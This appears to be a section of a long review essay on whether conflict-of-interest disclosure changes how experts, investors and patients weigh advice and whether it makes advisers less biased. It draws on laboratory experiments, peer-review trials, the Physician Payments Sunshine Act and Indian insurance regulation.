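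In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered seeing them, so most had not simply missed the email. Reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and tended to agree that they knew what effect a declaration should have on their own evaluation (averaging 3.93 on a five-point scale). They were less confident that a typical reviewer would know how to respond (3.19), much as patients worry more about other people's doctors than their own. The researchers also asked reviewers what score they would have given in the other group, and the answers were almost identical to their real scores. However, the survey reminded reviewers of those scores, so some may just have repeated them.

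Many reviewers probably saw little reason to adjust their scores. The trial counted a paper as conflicted if its authors answered yes to either of two broad questions, which covered government and university grants as well as company money. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported commercial funding. Even for conflicted papers, the average reviewer disagreed that the authors had "significant conflicts of interest" (2.11 out of 5, compared with 1.35 for the other papers). The trial is therefore strong evidence that the standard declaration form doesn't change reviewers' scores, but weaker evidence that reviewers would ignore a serious conflict.

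Alternatively, reviewers may have already been able to detect bias in the manuscripts without a declaration. John and colleagues doubt this, because reviewers who saw no declarations gave conflicted papers higher scores than other papers. But if stronger researchers attract more funding, their papers could score well even after reviewers had marked them down for bias.

### Why the two studies differ

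The physicians in Kesselheim's study read a few lines of text in which the funder stood out, and they saw different funders one after another. They also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. As John and colleagues point out, clinicians know they are supposed to distrust company-funded findings, so some may have given the answer they thought was correct. The reviewers at the *Annals* had a full manuscript to assess and a separate form about money. The journal had no agreed response to the form and gave them no instructions, so they could have recommended rejection, checked the methods more closely or asked for another expert.

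One experiment suggests that doctors discount for a conflict of interest only when they compare conflicted sources with unconflicted ones. *Failure to discount for conflict of interest when evaluating medical literature* (Silverman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2010) describes how 253 obstetricians and gynaecologists read one abstract about an invented drug. Some learned that the researcher had a conflict of interest, others that the person presenting the research had one, and the rest that there was no conflict. Willingness to prescribe the drug didn't differ significantly between the groups. But when asked directly to compare conflicted and unconflicted sources, 69% said they would discount for a researcher's conflict and 57% for a presenter's.

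Still, a short, easy-to-find disclosure is not enough to make expert readers discount a study. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of abstracts at 4.64 with an industry-funding disclosure and 4.76 without one, a difference chance could easily explain. They did rate abstracts with positive findings as less credible than those with negative findings (4.29 against 5.10). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with French general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

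In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues gave 749 British doctors a shortened review meant to guide clinical practice, on either gout or indigestion, with one of four conflict statements. Which statement the doctors saw made no significant difference to their confidence in either article. Fewer than one in ten invited doctors had volunteered, and the researchers could not tell whether participants thought the conflicts unimportant or paid them no attention.

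The task may matter too. A reviewer can think a company-funded paper deserves publication and still be reluctant to prescribe the drug. The physicians in Kesselheim's study also read about a grant and a consultancy from a company with an obvious stake in the result, whereas many of the reviewers read about grants from public bodies. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

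### What experts cite and recommend

Experts' real choices provide some evidence of discounting. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, collected more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles that disclosed conflicts were cited over two and a half times as often as those that disclosed none. Leuz and colleagues attribute this largely to drug companies choosing to work with successful researchers, so a simple comparison of citations would hide any discount.

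Adjusting for measurable signs of an article's quality narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers then studied a University of Chicago programme that recommends research to family doctors. Experts nominate fewer than 1% of the articles they see, and a team then decides which of those to recommend. Among 448 nominated articles, those with a disclosed drug-industry conflict were about 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to be recommended. When every author had a conflict, the difference was about 12 to 16 points. Both differences are large, given that the team recommended about 29% of the articles overall. However, company-funded articles may have been less suitable for family doctors for reasons the statistical controls didn't capture.

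Around 2001 and 2002, several leading journals tightened their disclosure policies, and some authors revealed industry ties for the first time. In a further test, Leuz and colleagues tracked citations to articles that these authors had already published without a disclosure, and to similar articles by authors who had no conflict to reveal. Citations to the first group fell by roughly 5% to 7% relative to the second. Because the articles had not changed, differences in their quality can't easily explain the fall.

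Citations fell more for review articles, which a careful reader would discount more because they leave authors more room for judgement and are therefore easier to slant. Citations also fell more for lesser-known researchers than for famous ones, perhaps because readers had less other information about them or because fame protected authors from some suspicion. The fall in citations shows that other researchers became less willing to use the work, but not that they corrected their view of a treatment by the right amount.

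These readers knew whose work they were citing and could remember a disclosure from one paper when they read another, while the *Annals* reviewers saw one anonymous manuscript at a time. That difference may explain why a modest discount appears in years of citations but not in reviewers' scores.

### Large and small investors

Cain expected institutional investors to be better than the public at allowing for conflicts, which can be checked against stock trades. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) studied how investors traded shares on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts' recommendations. Analysts tend to be too favourable, especially when they work for a bank that underwrote the company's shares (helped the company sell them to investors).

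Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trade size to separate large investors, mostly institutions, from small ones. Large investors treated each analyst recommendation as a step too generous, buying after a "strong buy", doing little after a "buy" and selling after a "hold". They discounted further when the analyst's employer was the company's underwriter. Small investors took the recommendations literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and doing little after "hold", and they did not adjust for the underwriting tie.

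This is better evidence that experience and resources help investors discount bias than that disclosure does. A professional investor sees many recommendations, learns how rarely analysts say "sell", and can pay for other research. Small investors may not have known about the underwriting tie, or may have found it too much trouble to look up. Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider both naivety and the expense and effort of getting information as explanations. Recommendations also use a short, standard scale, which makes analysts' usual slant much easier to learn than the slant in a medical paper.

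### How much research measures results?

Even an expert reader can't allow for a conflict that an author doesn't disclose. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham et al., 2025) reviewed 81 papers, published between 2009 and 2023, on policies for handling conflicts in biomedical research. Some compared authors' declarations with payment records. The share of declarations that matched completely ranged from 1% in a study of eye journals to 94% in a study of surgical meetings. Another study found that, of physicians who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices and later published in the field, only 15% consistently named the company in their papers.

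Most of the research is about whether rules exist and whether people follow them. Of the 81 papers, 34 surveyed conflict-of-interest policies, 19 checked whether authors had made the required disclosures, 16 compared disclosures with other records, and 16 examined the policies' effects. Some papers did more than one of these. The compliance studies recorded only whether a statement was present, so an incomplete statement could still count as compliance.

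The evidence supports a more cautious conclusion than that of Graham and colleagues, who say disclosure policies are not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias. Their discussion of professional readers cites the experiments by Silverman and John and the French trial, none of which found a clear discount, but omits Kesselheim's, which found a substantial one. The papers they review on the effects of disclosure also include opinion surveys and ethical analyses, which can't establish whether disclosure changes what readers do. The studies that measured readers' responses usually recorded confidence in a paper, a quality score, trust, or willingness to join a trial, none of which shows whether doctors made better decisions or patients received better treatment.

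## When does disclosure make advisers less biased?

Disclosure can help clients even if they never learn to discount advice properly, because it may make advisers slant their advice less. In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, disclosure made advisers slant their advice more. Other researchers have let advisers refuse the conflict, placed them in professional roles or given them something to lose, and in some of these experiments disclosure improved the advice.

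### Turning the conflict down

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers refuse a conflict of interest. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. The client, who never met the adviser, saw only nine of the dots, received the adviser's figure, and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10.

In one experiment, with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh, every adviser had a conflict of interest: they earned $5 if their client overestimated the number of dots, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had with the coin jars. Two-thirds of the advisers who had to disclose gave a figure so high that a client who followed it would earn nothing, compared with one-third of those who did not disclose.

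Sah and Loewenstein then let 101 new advisers choose how they would be paid. They could receive $5 if the client's guess was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. They knew before choosing whether the client would see their choice. Another experiment repeated this with 248 university alumni as advisers and students as clients, and added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose.

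| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers refusing the conflict | Average advice, dots above the truth | Clients within 10 dots | Client's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict imposed | None | – | 29 | 28% | $1.37 |
| | Required | – | 92 | 13% | $0.65 |
| Conflict optional, Pittsburgh | None | 37% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| | Required | 67% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
| Conflict optional, alumni | None | 61% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
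| | Required | 84% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| | Adviser's choice | 76% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

Among the alumni, all the improvement came from refusals. Advisers who refused the conflict were within one dot of the truth on average, whatever the disclosure rule. Those who accepted it gave figures about 144 dots too high when the conflict stayed hidden and 146 too high when they had to disclose it. In Pittsburgh, advisers who accepted and disclosed slanted their advice by 52 dots, compared with 99 for those who accepted and did not disclose, but only 17 advisers accepted and disclosed, and chance could easily explain the gap. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who choose a conflict may not feel that disclosing it entitles them to give biased advice, because they can't tell themselves they had no alternative. People willing to accept a conflict they must disclose may also differ from other advisers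 to begin with.

Most advisers who refused a conflict of interest gave an ethical reason (74% in Pittsburgh and 56% among the alumni). In Pittsburgh, those who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted. Clients trusted unconflicted advisers more than conflicted ones when they could see how their adviser was paid, and trusted both about equally when they couldn't.

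An adviser who can't refuse can't earn that credit, and may face the disclosure penalty that Sah and Feiler found even for good advice. The adviser therefore has less to gain from restraint but still has reasons to exaggerate.

Advisers also have to be able to afford to refuse a conflict of interest. In these experiments, advisers who refused kept their client and could still earn $5. A doctor who turns down a speaking fee also keeps her patients, but an assessor that depends on fees from the firms it assesses might have to stop doing assessments.

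Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the temptation is greater, because few patients will mind a free pen but many will mind a free holiday, so a doctor loses more trust by accepting the more tempting gift. This works only if people react more strongly to bigger conflicts, and the *Insinuation Anxiety* experiments found no sign that they do.

### When silence is an option

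Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as mandatory disclosure. All 65 alumni who refused the conflict disclosed that they had refused it, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed that they had accepted it. Those 11 did so mostly because they thought the client had a right to know, though two hoped disclosure would persuade the client to help them.

In this design, however, clients learned when an adviser had declined to disclose, and advisers knew that they would. In other settings, people often don't notice when information is withheld. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios did not show to critics before release. These films earned more at the box office than films with bad reviews, because some cinemagoers didn't realise what the missing reviews implied.

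German doctors could also protect their reputations without turning down drug company money, because disclosure was voluntary. Stoll (2020), in *Unintended Effects of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied a scheme in which drug companies published their payments to individual doctors only if the doctors consented. An estimated 31% consented for 2015 and 25% for 2016. The journalists who compiled the payments into a public database also offered a list for those who had taken nothing, but by June 2020 only 531 health professionals were on it. Most of the surveyed doctors who had deliberately withheld consent blamed public opinion and press coverage. Some complained that the press attacked doctors who disclosed and left the others alone.

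A mandatory rule prevents that, but Cain warns that advisers may rearrange their affairs to avoid meeting the technical conditions for disclosure, even when doing so is costly. If a rule covered only payments above $5,000, for example, a company could pay an adviser $4,900. The adviser would not have to disclose the payment but would have almost as much reason to be biased.

### Reminding advisers whom they work for

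Advisers who can't avoid a conflict of interest may still give less biased advice if disclosing it reminds them of their duty. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, tested this in a series of studies with real money at stake. Members of the public played the advisers in some studies, and professional medical and financial advisers took part in others.

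When members of the public gave advice, disclosure tended to make them slant it more in a financial setting and less in a medical one. Sah argues that disclosure draws attention to what people think is normal in that setting, and they expect doctors to put patients first but financial advisers to look after themselves. Professionals in both fields typically gave less biased advice when they disclosed. Financial advisers' own norms often include putting clients first, whatever the public may think of them.

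Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict* (2021) reports a talk in which Sah compared disclosures to calorie labels. The labels remind people to think about nutrition, but can lead them to eat either more or less, because people differ in what they consider healthy. Similarly, disclosure prompts advisers to ask what someone like them should do in this situation, and the answer depends on where they work. Advisers under heavy pressure to make a profit may decide to put themselves first, and disclosure could then increase their bias. Sah concludes that some workplaces may need to change their norms before they introduce disclosure.

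Norms may also explain part of the original coin-jar result, since students paid to mislead anonymous strangers had little reason to think the strangers' interests should come first. But if norms matter, the effect of a disclosure rule is hard to predict, because two firms in the same profession may have different cultures and a regulator can't easily observe them.

### Investors who can walk away or punish

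Church and Kuang (2009) thought the coin-jar task was too unlike financial markets, where investors can keep their money or take action against a bad adviser. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, they paired 202 students as advisers and investors for a single round. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and decided how many to put into a risky asset whose value was a whole number from 1 to 100. Investors who guessed the value to within 10 doubled the points they had put in, and the others lost half of theirs.

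Only the adviser knew that the value lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was 38, the midpoint. Advisers earned 100 points plus 40% of the investor's guess, but lost this bonus if the investor put nothing into the asset.

Some investors could also have the adviser fined for bad advice. Before learning the result, they chose whether to pay 10 points to have the adviser fined 25 points if they lost money. The fine applied only if the advice was more than 10 away from the true value of 32, and the investor received none of it. The fine was about as large as the most an adviser could gain by talking an investor up from 38 to 100.

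| | Average distance of advice from 38 | Investor's average error | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden, no fines | 20 | 22 | $9.30 |
| Conflict hidden, fines possible | 20 | 23 | $10.20 |
| Conflict disclosed, no fines | 15 | 22 | $11.20 |
| Conflict disclosed, fines possible | 10 | 14 | $13.40 |

The combination of disclosure and fines did significantly better than the other three arrangements taken together, on all three measures. Disclosure without fines did not make advisers more biased, although it had with the coin jars. Church and Kuang think this was because advisers had to look honest to get the investor to invest. Without fines, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict put nothing into the asset, while every investor who didn't know put something in.

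The evidence that fines added anything to disclosure is weaker. Each arrangement had only 21 to 31 pairs, and the advice varied a lot. Judging by the published averages and spreads, neither the drop from 15 to 10 when fines were added to disclosure nor the drop from 20 to 10 when disclosure was added to fines would be statistically significant on its own.

Church and Kuang's explanation doesn't fit the investors' behaviour very well either. They expected only investors who knew about the conflict to punish advisers. But 29% of investors who didn't know about it chose to punish, compared with 15% of those who knew, a difference that could be due to chance. Advisers may have feared a reaction to disclosure that investors did not have.

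Investors were no better at discounting advice than the estimators in earlier experiments. Their guesses stayed close to the advice in every arrangement, and their earnings depended mainly on how slanted it was. When disclosure helped them, it did so by changing what advisers told them or, in a few cases, by persuading them to keep their money.

### Reputation

Few clients can have an adviser fined, but many can take their business elsewhere or warn others. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) tested whether these risks restrain advisers, using a number-guessing game. At first, disclosure made advisers' reports more biased, as in the coin-jar experiment. As advisers gained experience and had reputations to protect, this effect shrank or even reversed. In their 2006 working paper, *Disclosing conflict of interest*, Koch and Schmidt argue that the harm from disclosure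 may matter little in auditing, where the main actors are experienced.

Koch and Schmidt also found that advisers could build reputations more easily when a conflict was kept hidden. One possible reason is that a client who knows about the conflict may blame every mistake on greed, so the adviser has less to gain from being careful.

Deck and Tracy made reputation central to the coin-jar task and found that disclosure still did harm. Their 36 advisers and 36 clients played 29 rounds. In each round, advisers estimated the values of two jars, A and B, from pictures. In most rounds, the client chose between two advisers after seeing their average star ratings, then read the chosen adviser's estimates and picked a jar. The adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if that client picked jar A. After picking, the client learned the value of the chosen jar and the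 value of the other to within $2, then rated the adviser from one to five stars.

Most jars appeared once as jar A and once as jar B, so Deck and Tracy could compare an adviser's estimates of the same jar with and without a bonus. The bonus made no detectable difference when the conflict was hidden, but when clients knew about the conflict, advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher with the bonus than without it.

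An extra star over the rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points, with or without disclosure. But slanting their advice barely lowered advisers' ratings, which averaged 3.40 stars with disclosure and 3.49 without, a difference chance could explain. For the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about the bonus were about 12 percentage points more likely to pick jar A. Deck and Tracy suggest that these clients may have underestimated the conflict and wanted to help the adviser earn more. Deck and Tracy also describe the slant as hard for clients to detect. Advisers had created it partly by raising their estimates for jar A and partly by lowering those for jar B.

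The harm was small, about 3% of the value of an average jar. It was far larger in the original coin-jar experiment, though advisers there had more to gain from exaggerating. Each condition here had only 18 advisers, and the slant was only marginally significant in some analyses. Deck and Tracy point out that reputation may have worked so well without disclosure because advisers earned most of their money from being chosen and clients learned at least roughly what they had missed. The results might differ if advisers had a bigger bonus or clients never found out.

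### Does disclosure only deter obvious lies?

Cain and Banker base their complaint about detectable lying on the designs of three of these studies: Koch and Schmidt's, Church and Kuang's, and Sah's. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Feedback then often showed the client that the adviser had lied. A disclosed conflict is far more damaging when the client has proof of a lie than when the advice merely turned out badly. Cain and Banker contrast these advisers with doctors who took money from opioid manufacturers and overprescribed the drugs. Many of those doctors probably believed, or could plausibly claim to believe, that their patients needed the drugs for pain.

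The objection fits Koch and Schmidt's experiment well and helps explain why Deck and Tracy got a different result. In Deck and Tracy's experiment, nobody could prove that an adviser had lied about a jar of coins, and disclosure made the advice worse. But ratings alone had kept those advisers unbiased on average while the conflict was hidden, so reputation can restrain advisers even when clients can't prove they lied.

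Church and Kuang's results are only partly open to the same criticism. When the conflict was hidden, the advice was 20 points away from 38 on average, so many advisers must have given numbers they knew were impossible. The experimenters also imposed the fine automatically once an investor had asked for it. Church and Kuang concede that outside the laboratory it is hard to tell a dishonest adviser from an unlucky one, which would weaken the threat of a fine. But investors didn't need to catch a lie to stay out, because they decided whether to invest before they saw any result, and some declined simply because they knew about the conflict.

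According to Cain and Banker, the medical advisers in some of Sah's experiments on norms knew that the option they were paid to recommend was worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly believe in theirs. The medical advisers may therefore have held back because they had no excuse for biased advice, rather than because of medical norms. When Sah gave advisers no excuse in either setting, disclosure still reduced bias under medical norms. Cain and Banker accept this as evidence about deliberate lying, but not about bias that advisers are unaware of.

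A doctor who already believes she puts patients first may not change anything when reminded to do so. In *Policy solutions to conflicts of interest*, Sah (2017) acknowledges that conflicts can lead good people to cross ethical lines without meaning to. But in the Cambridge talk, Sah says professionals may follow a standard when reminded of it even if they don't recognise their own bias. This seems most plausible for standards that require a particular action, such as offering a second opinion, because a doctor can do that without admitting to being biased.

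Cain and Banker don't discuss the dot experiments, which are the hardest to reconcile with their objection. When Sah and Loewenstein imposed the conflict, advisers knew the exact number of dots, so any inflated figure was a deliberate lie. Disclosure still led more of them to lie, and their clients, who had seen nine dots out of 900, couldn't catch them. Disclosure can therefore fail even when the bias is deliberate. Giving advisers the chance to refuse the conflict reversed the result. That should also reduce unintended bias, since an adviser who has turned down the money no longer has a financial reason to slant the advice, knowingly or not.

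Unintended bias could still affect whether advisers refuse a conflict of interest. The advisers in the dot experiments could see that they would earn $10 only if the client went badly wrong, but a doctor who is confident of her own objectivity may see nothing unethical in a consulting fee. She would then refuse the fee only if she cared how it looked to others.

### What separates improvement from harm

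Disclosure is most likely to improve advice when advisers can realistically avoid the conflict, know in advance that clients will hear about it, and can't hide it by staying silent. Avoiding the conflict is the only way to make advice less biased without requiring anyone to judge the advice itself. A rule that applies only after an adviser has signed a contract comes too late to prevent the conflict.

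If the adviser can't refuse the conflict of interest, the effect of disclosure on bias depends on what the adviser expects to lose by slanting the advice. Clients have some protection if they can leave, and a penalty may add to it if someone can show that the advice was bad. A strong norm of putting clients first also helps, at least against deliberate bias. Combining disclosure with concern for reputation is less reliable, because the advisers in Deck and Tracy's study were honest until clients learned of their conflict.

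Disclosure without these safeguards isn't always harmful. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which advisers were about as deceptive with disclosure as without it. They didn't expect clients to react strongly to the disclosure, and they didn't consider deception more acceptable because of it.

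## What happened when doctors and financial advisers had to disclose?

American drug companies have to publish what they pay individual doctors, who, unlike German doctors, can't refuse consent. According to a researcher interviewed by BioPharma Dive, Minnesota passed the first such law in the 1990s, and Vermont, Massachusetts and a few other states followed. In 2010 Congress passed a national version, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Companies began recording payments for the government in August 2013, and the first records appeared in September 2014 on a public website called Open Payments. The records cover speaking and consulting fees, travel, research funding, and even meals worth about $10. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) cites a government estimate that complying costs the industry $180 million a year.

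Under these laws, the company reports the payment, and the doctor does not have to mention it to anyone. Patients who want to know have to look it up. Researchers can therefore study how doctors respond to the prospect of publicity separately from how patients respond to the information. The laws also took effect months before anyone could read the records, which makes the two responses easier to separate.

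### Did doctors prescribe differently?

Companies mostly pay doctors to promote branded drugs, which often cost far more than a generic that works about as well. If these payments sway doctors and disclosure weakens that influence, doctors should prescribe fewer branded drugs.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) tested this in *Let the Sunshine In* using the Massachusetts law, which took effect in summer 2009. They used a large health insurer's records to compare doctors in Massachusetts with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where the law did not apply. Anything that affected both sides of the border equally, such as a new generic drug, should not distort the comparison.

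INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives very large estimates of the effects. Relative to the neighbouring states, branded prescriptions in Massachusetts fell by 46% to 54% for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), 50% to 56% for antidepressants and 31% to 32% for antipsychotics. Prescriptions for generics in the same classes also fell, by 25% to 33%, although companies that make generics don't usually pay doctors. Guo and her co-authors suspect that doctors had started checking themselves for overdiagnosis and so prescribed less overall.

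Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, also found that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer branded drugs after the law. They tracked prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in five states over four years. Their estimate seems to have been much smaller. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports a fall of about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, from what looks like an earlier version of the study with slightly fewer doctors and drugs.

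The wide gap between the estimates is hard to explain. The doctors in the version with the 4% figure worked at academic medical centres, some of which already restricted visits from drug company salespeople, so the law may have changed less there. The larger figures come from a single insurer. If that insurer lost patients in Massachusetts and the analysis didn't fully allow for it, both branded and generic prescriptions would have appeared to fall. Both studies support the conclusion that prescribing fell, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

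Chao and Larkin detected part of the fall before Massachusetts released any payment data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused that part by reacting to the records. They suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased. Most of the fall came from doctors who had prescribed the most branded drugs before the law, and it was greatest for drugs with large sales forces. Company influence was probably strongest among these doctors and drugs.

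However, the doctors who took the most money after the law did not significantly change their prescribing, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This is compatible with a large fall in prescribing among the heaviest prescribers. The payment records began only with the law, so the doctors at the top of them had kept accepting meals and fees knowing that the public would find out. Doctors who cared more about appearances had probably stopped by then.

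Besides requiring disclosure, Massachusetts imposed a code of conduct that limited what companies could give doctors. Some of the early fall may therefore have come from dinners that companies could no longer offer, rather than from doctors worrying about publicity. A comparison with neighbouring states can't separate the two effects.

### What the national law added

The national law made gifts public but left them legal, so it is a cleaner test of disclosure. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the border counties of New York, Rhode Island and New Hampshire, for whom disclosure was new, with a control group of doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, who had been subject to it for years. The sample had 1,249 doctors, with prescriptions from 2011 to 2015 paid for by three national insurers.

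New prescriptions for branded statins fell by 7% relative to the control group, while generic prescriptions hardly changed. The fall was 15% among the third of doctors whose patients had the highest drug spending before the law. As in Massachusetts, doctors reacted early. The decline was largest after companies started recording payments but before the government published them.

The two groups of doctors were not closely matched. Those in the newly affected states wrote about 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month, four times as many as the control group, and still twice as many after adjusting for the number of insured patients nearby. Doctors who prescribe more branded drugs can cut back more when those drugs become less popular or insurers discourage their use, even without disclosure. Li and colleagues found that prescribing in the two groups had followed parallel trends before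 the government proposed its rules, but they had only 11 months of data from that period. They also found a decline when they excluded statins whose patents expired during the study.

In 2021 the government extended Open Payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 440,136 of them with about 812,000 doctors, using seven years of records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Generics' share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more in the newly covered group than among doctors. Generics already made up 85% of the group's prescriptions, so the difference is equivalent to switching roughly one in 65 of its branded prescriptions to generics. The difference is statistically clear because the sample is so large,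 but Nadeem and colleagues think it is probably too small to matter clinically.

There are several possible reasons why the second extension had a smaller effect than the first. Among those who received anything, nurse practitioners and their colleagues got about $500 a year on average, compared with about $2,700 for doctors. Averaging across every kind of drug could also hide a larger effect on the few that companies promote most heavily. The extension coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. The two groups' prescribing trends also differed slightly before the extension, and an estimated effect as small as 0.23 points depends heavily on the statistical correction for that difference.

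### Fewer meals, but the same fees

Disclosure should reduce payments. Doctors can avoid an embarrassing entry by turning the money down, as many advisers did in the dot experiments, and companies can decide that a payment is no longer worth the publicity.

Small payments fell somewhat. Cheng and colleagues studied meals and travel paid for by AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer between 2012 and 2019, comparing Massachusetts and Minnesota with the states around them. After the national law, the companies bought meals for about 890 fewer doctors a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to the trend in the state that already had disclosure. Spending on meals fell by about $47,000 a year around Minnesota and about $113,000 around Massachusetts, though the Massachusetts drop could be due to chance. Travel payments showed no clear change. Each comparison rests on only 16 annual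 figures, and those from before the law came from a different source, a database that the news organisation ProPublica built from the companies' own reports.

*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* draws on a 2007 legal settlement that required makers of hip and knee implants to publish their payments before the national law took effect. It links the national law to more payments to surgeons, mainly for food and drink, but a lower median value. The change in research payments did not differ between the groups.

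Disclosure may remove many small conflicts of interest but leave the most serious ones, those involving the largest fees, in place. Drug companies gave American doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, according to *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021). A 2017 version of the paper reports that popular doctors and heavy prescribers continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure. A doctor loses almost nothing by giving up a $15 sandwich, but one who earns tens of thousands of dollars from speaking has a good reason to put up with being listed.

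### Insurance agents who changed products

Indian life insurance agents avoided disclosing their commissions while still earning them. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, ran field experiments in which agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions, even though a better alternative existed whatever the customer's preferences. Agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs, and they seemed to care more about how much customers would pay in premiums than about how much cover they needed. A follow-up survey suggested that some of the bad advice came from agents not knowing the products well.

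From 1 July 2010, the insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on equity-linked life insurance, whose value depends on the stock market (Plausibly Exogenous, *Insurance Agents*, 2025). Agents responded by recommending other products that also paid high commissions but had no disclosure requirement.

Unlike the advisers who had to disclose in the dot experiments, the Indian agents could avoid disclosure and keep the conflict, so they did. Their reaction implies that disclosure mattered to them because they expected customers to object to the commissions, or perhaps to ask for a share. But the customers they then told about a different product were no better protected than before. Cain had warned that advisers would respond this way. A rule covering every product would have stopped agents from avoiding disclosure by switching products, though we can't tell from the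 Indian case whether they would then have given better advice or looked for another way to avoid it.

### Why moral licensing is hard to see in these studies

Disclosure might give doctors a moral licence, making them feel freer to favour a company's drug once its payments are public. Prescriptions for branded drugs fell on average, so any such effect was weaker than the effects that reduced prescribing. The average could still hide it if some doctors cut back to protect their reputations while others prescribed more because they felt that being listed had met their obligation. The Massachusetts doctors who took the most money and didn't change their prescribing might have felt licensed, or they might not have cared that their payments were public.

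The laws also make moral licensing unlikely. In the laboratory, advisers could reason that they had given the client fair warning. A doctor whose payments are listed on a government website hasn't told the patient about them, and can guess that the patient hasn't looked. The lack of a visible backlash is therefore weak evidence of how doctors would act if they had to disclose a fee face to face.

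The researchers also don't know what the doctors privately believed, as they did for the coin-jar advisers. A branded prescription may be the right one, so a fall in branded prescribing is not necessarily a fall in bias. The fall may have come from doctors accepting fewer payments, from the same payment influencing them less, or from both, and moral licensing concerns only the influence of a payment.

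Similarly, when agents in the Indian study stopped recommending the product that required disclosure, nobody could observe whether disclosing would have made them push it harder. The agents who kept recommending it may already have differed from the rest.

A direct test would keep the payments fixed, randomly choose which patients are told about them, tell the doctor which patients know, and record what the doctor recommends. One experiment randomised which patients were told, but it measured only how the patients reacted.

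### Patients who got a letter

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,903 patients of a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. All of them had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The hospital sent every patient a reminder letter, and a random selection of the letters also disclosed the doctor's financial ties. Some of these disclosures explained the risks of such ties, the benefits, or both.

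The disclosure came from the hospital and reached patients at home, so insinuation anxiety should have been weaker than in a face-to-face disclosure.

Patients who received a disclosure were no more likely than other patients to cancel or miss their appointments. Of the 1,276 patients who attended an eligible appointment, 867 completed a survey afterwards. Those who received the disclosure knew significantly more about their doctor's financial ties but trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as the others did. Explaining the risks or the benefits made no significant difference. Only 6% of the patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

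Sah thinks patients found reasons to keep trusting a doctor they needed. Finding another specialist is hard for someone who is ill, and the letter didn't name one without industry ties. Patients may also have assumed, as people often do, that conflicts affect other people's doctors but not their own. But a patient who trusts a doctor and keeps the appointment can still ask whether a cheaper drug would do. The experiment didn't measure whether patients asked such questions or followed the doctor's recommendations, so it can't rule out that disclosure helped some of them discount the doctor's advice during the appointment.

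### Patients who had to look it up

Most patients never get a disclosure letter, though they say they would like the information. Young, Xie and Schmidt (2017) surveyed 1,005 American adults for *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, and 63.5% said it was somewhat or very important, when choosing a doctor, to know about benefits the doctor receives, such as free dinners and paid lectures. The question began with a statement that such benefits can influence prescribing, which probably raised the figure.

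Very few patients learn about payments to their doctors, even when the information is public. *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry* cites national surveys by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, in which the share of patients who knew that payment information was public rose from 9.8% in 2014, just before Open Payments launched, to 12.9% in 2016. In 2016, only 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had received any payments.

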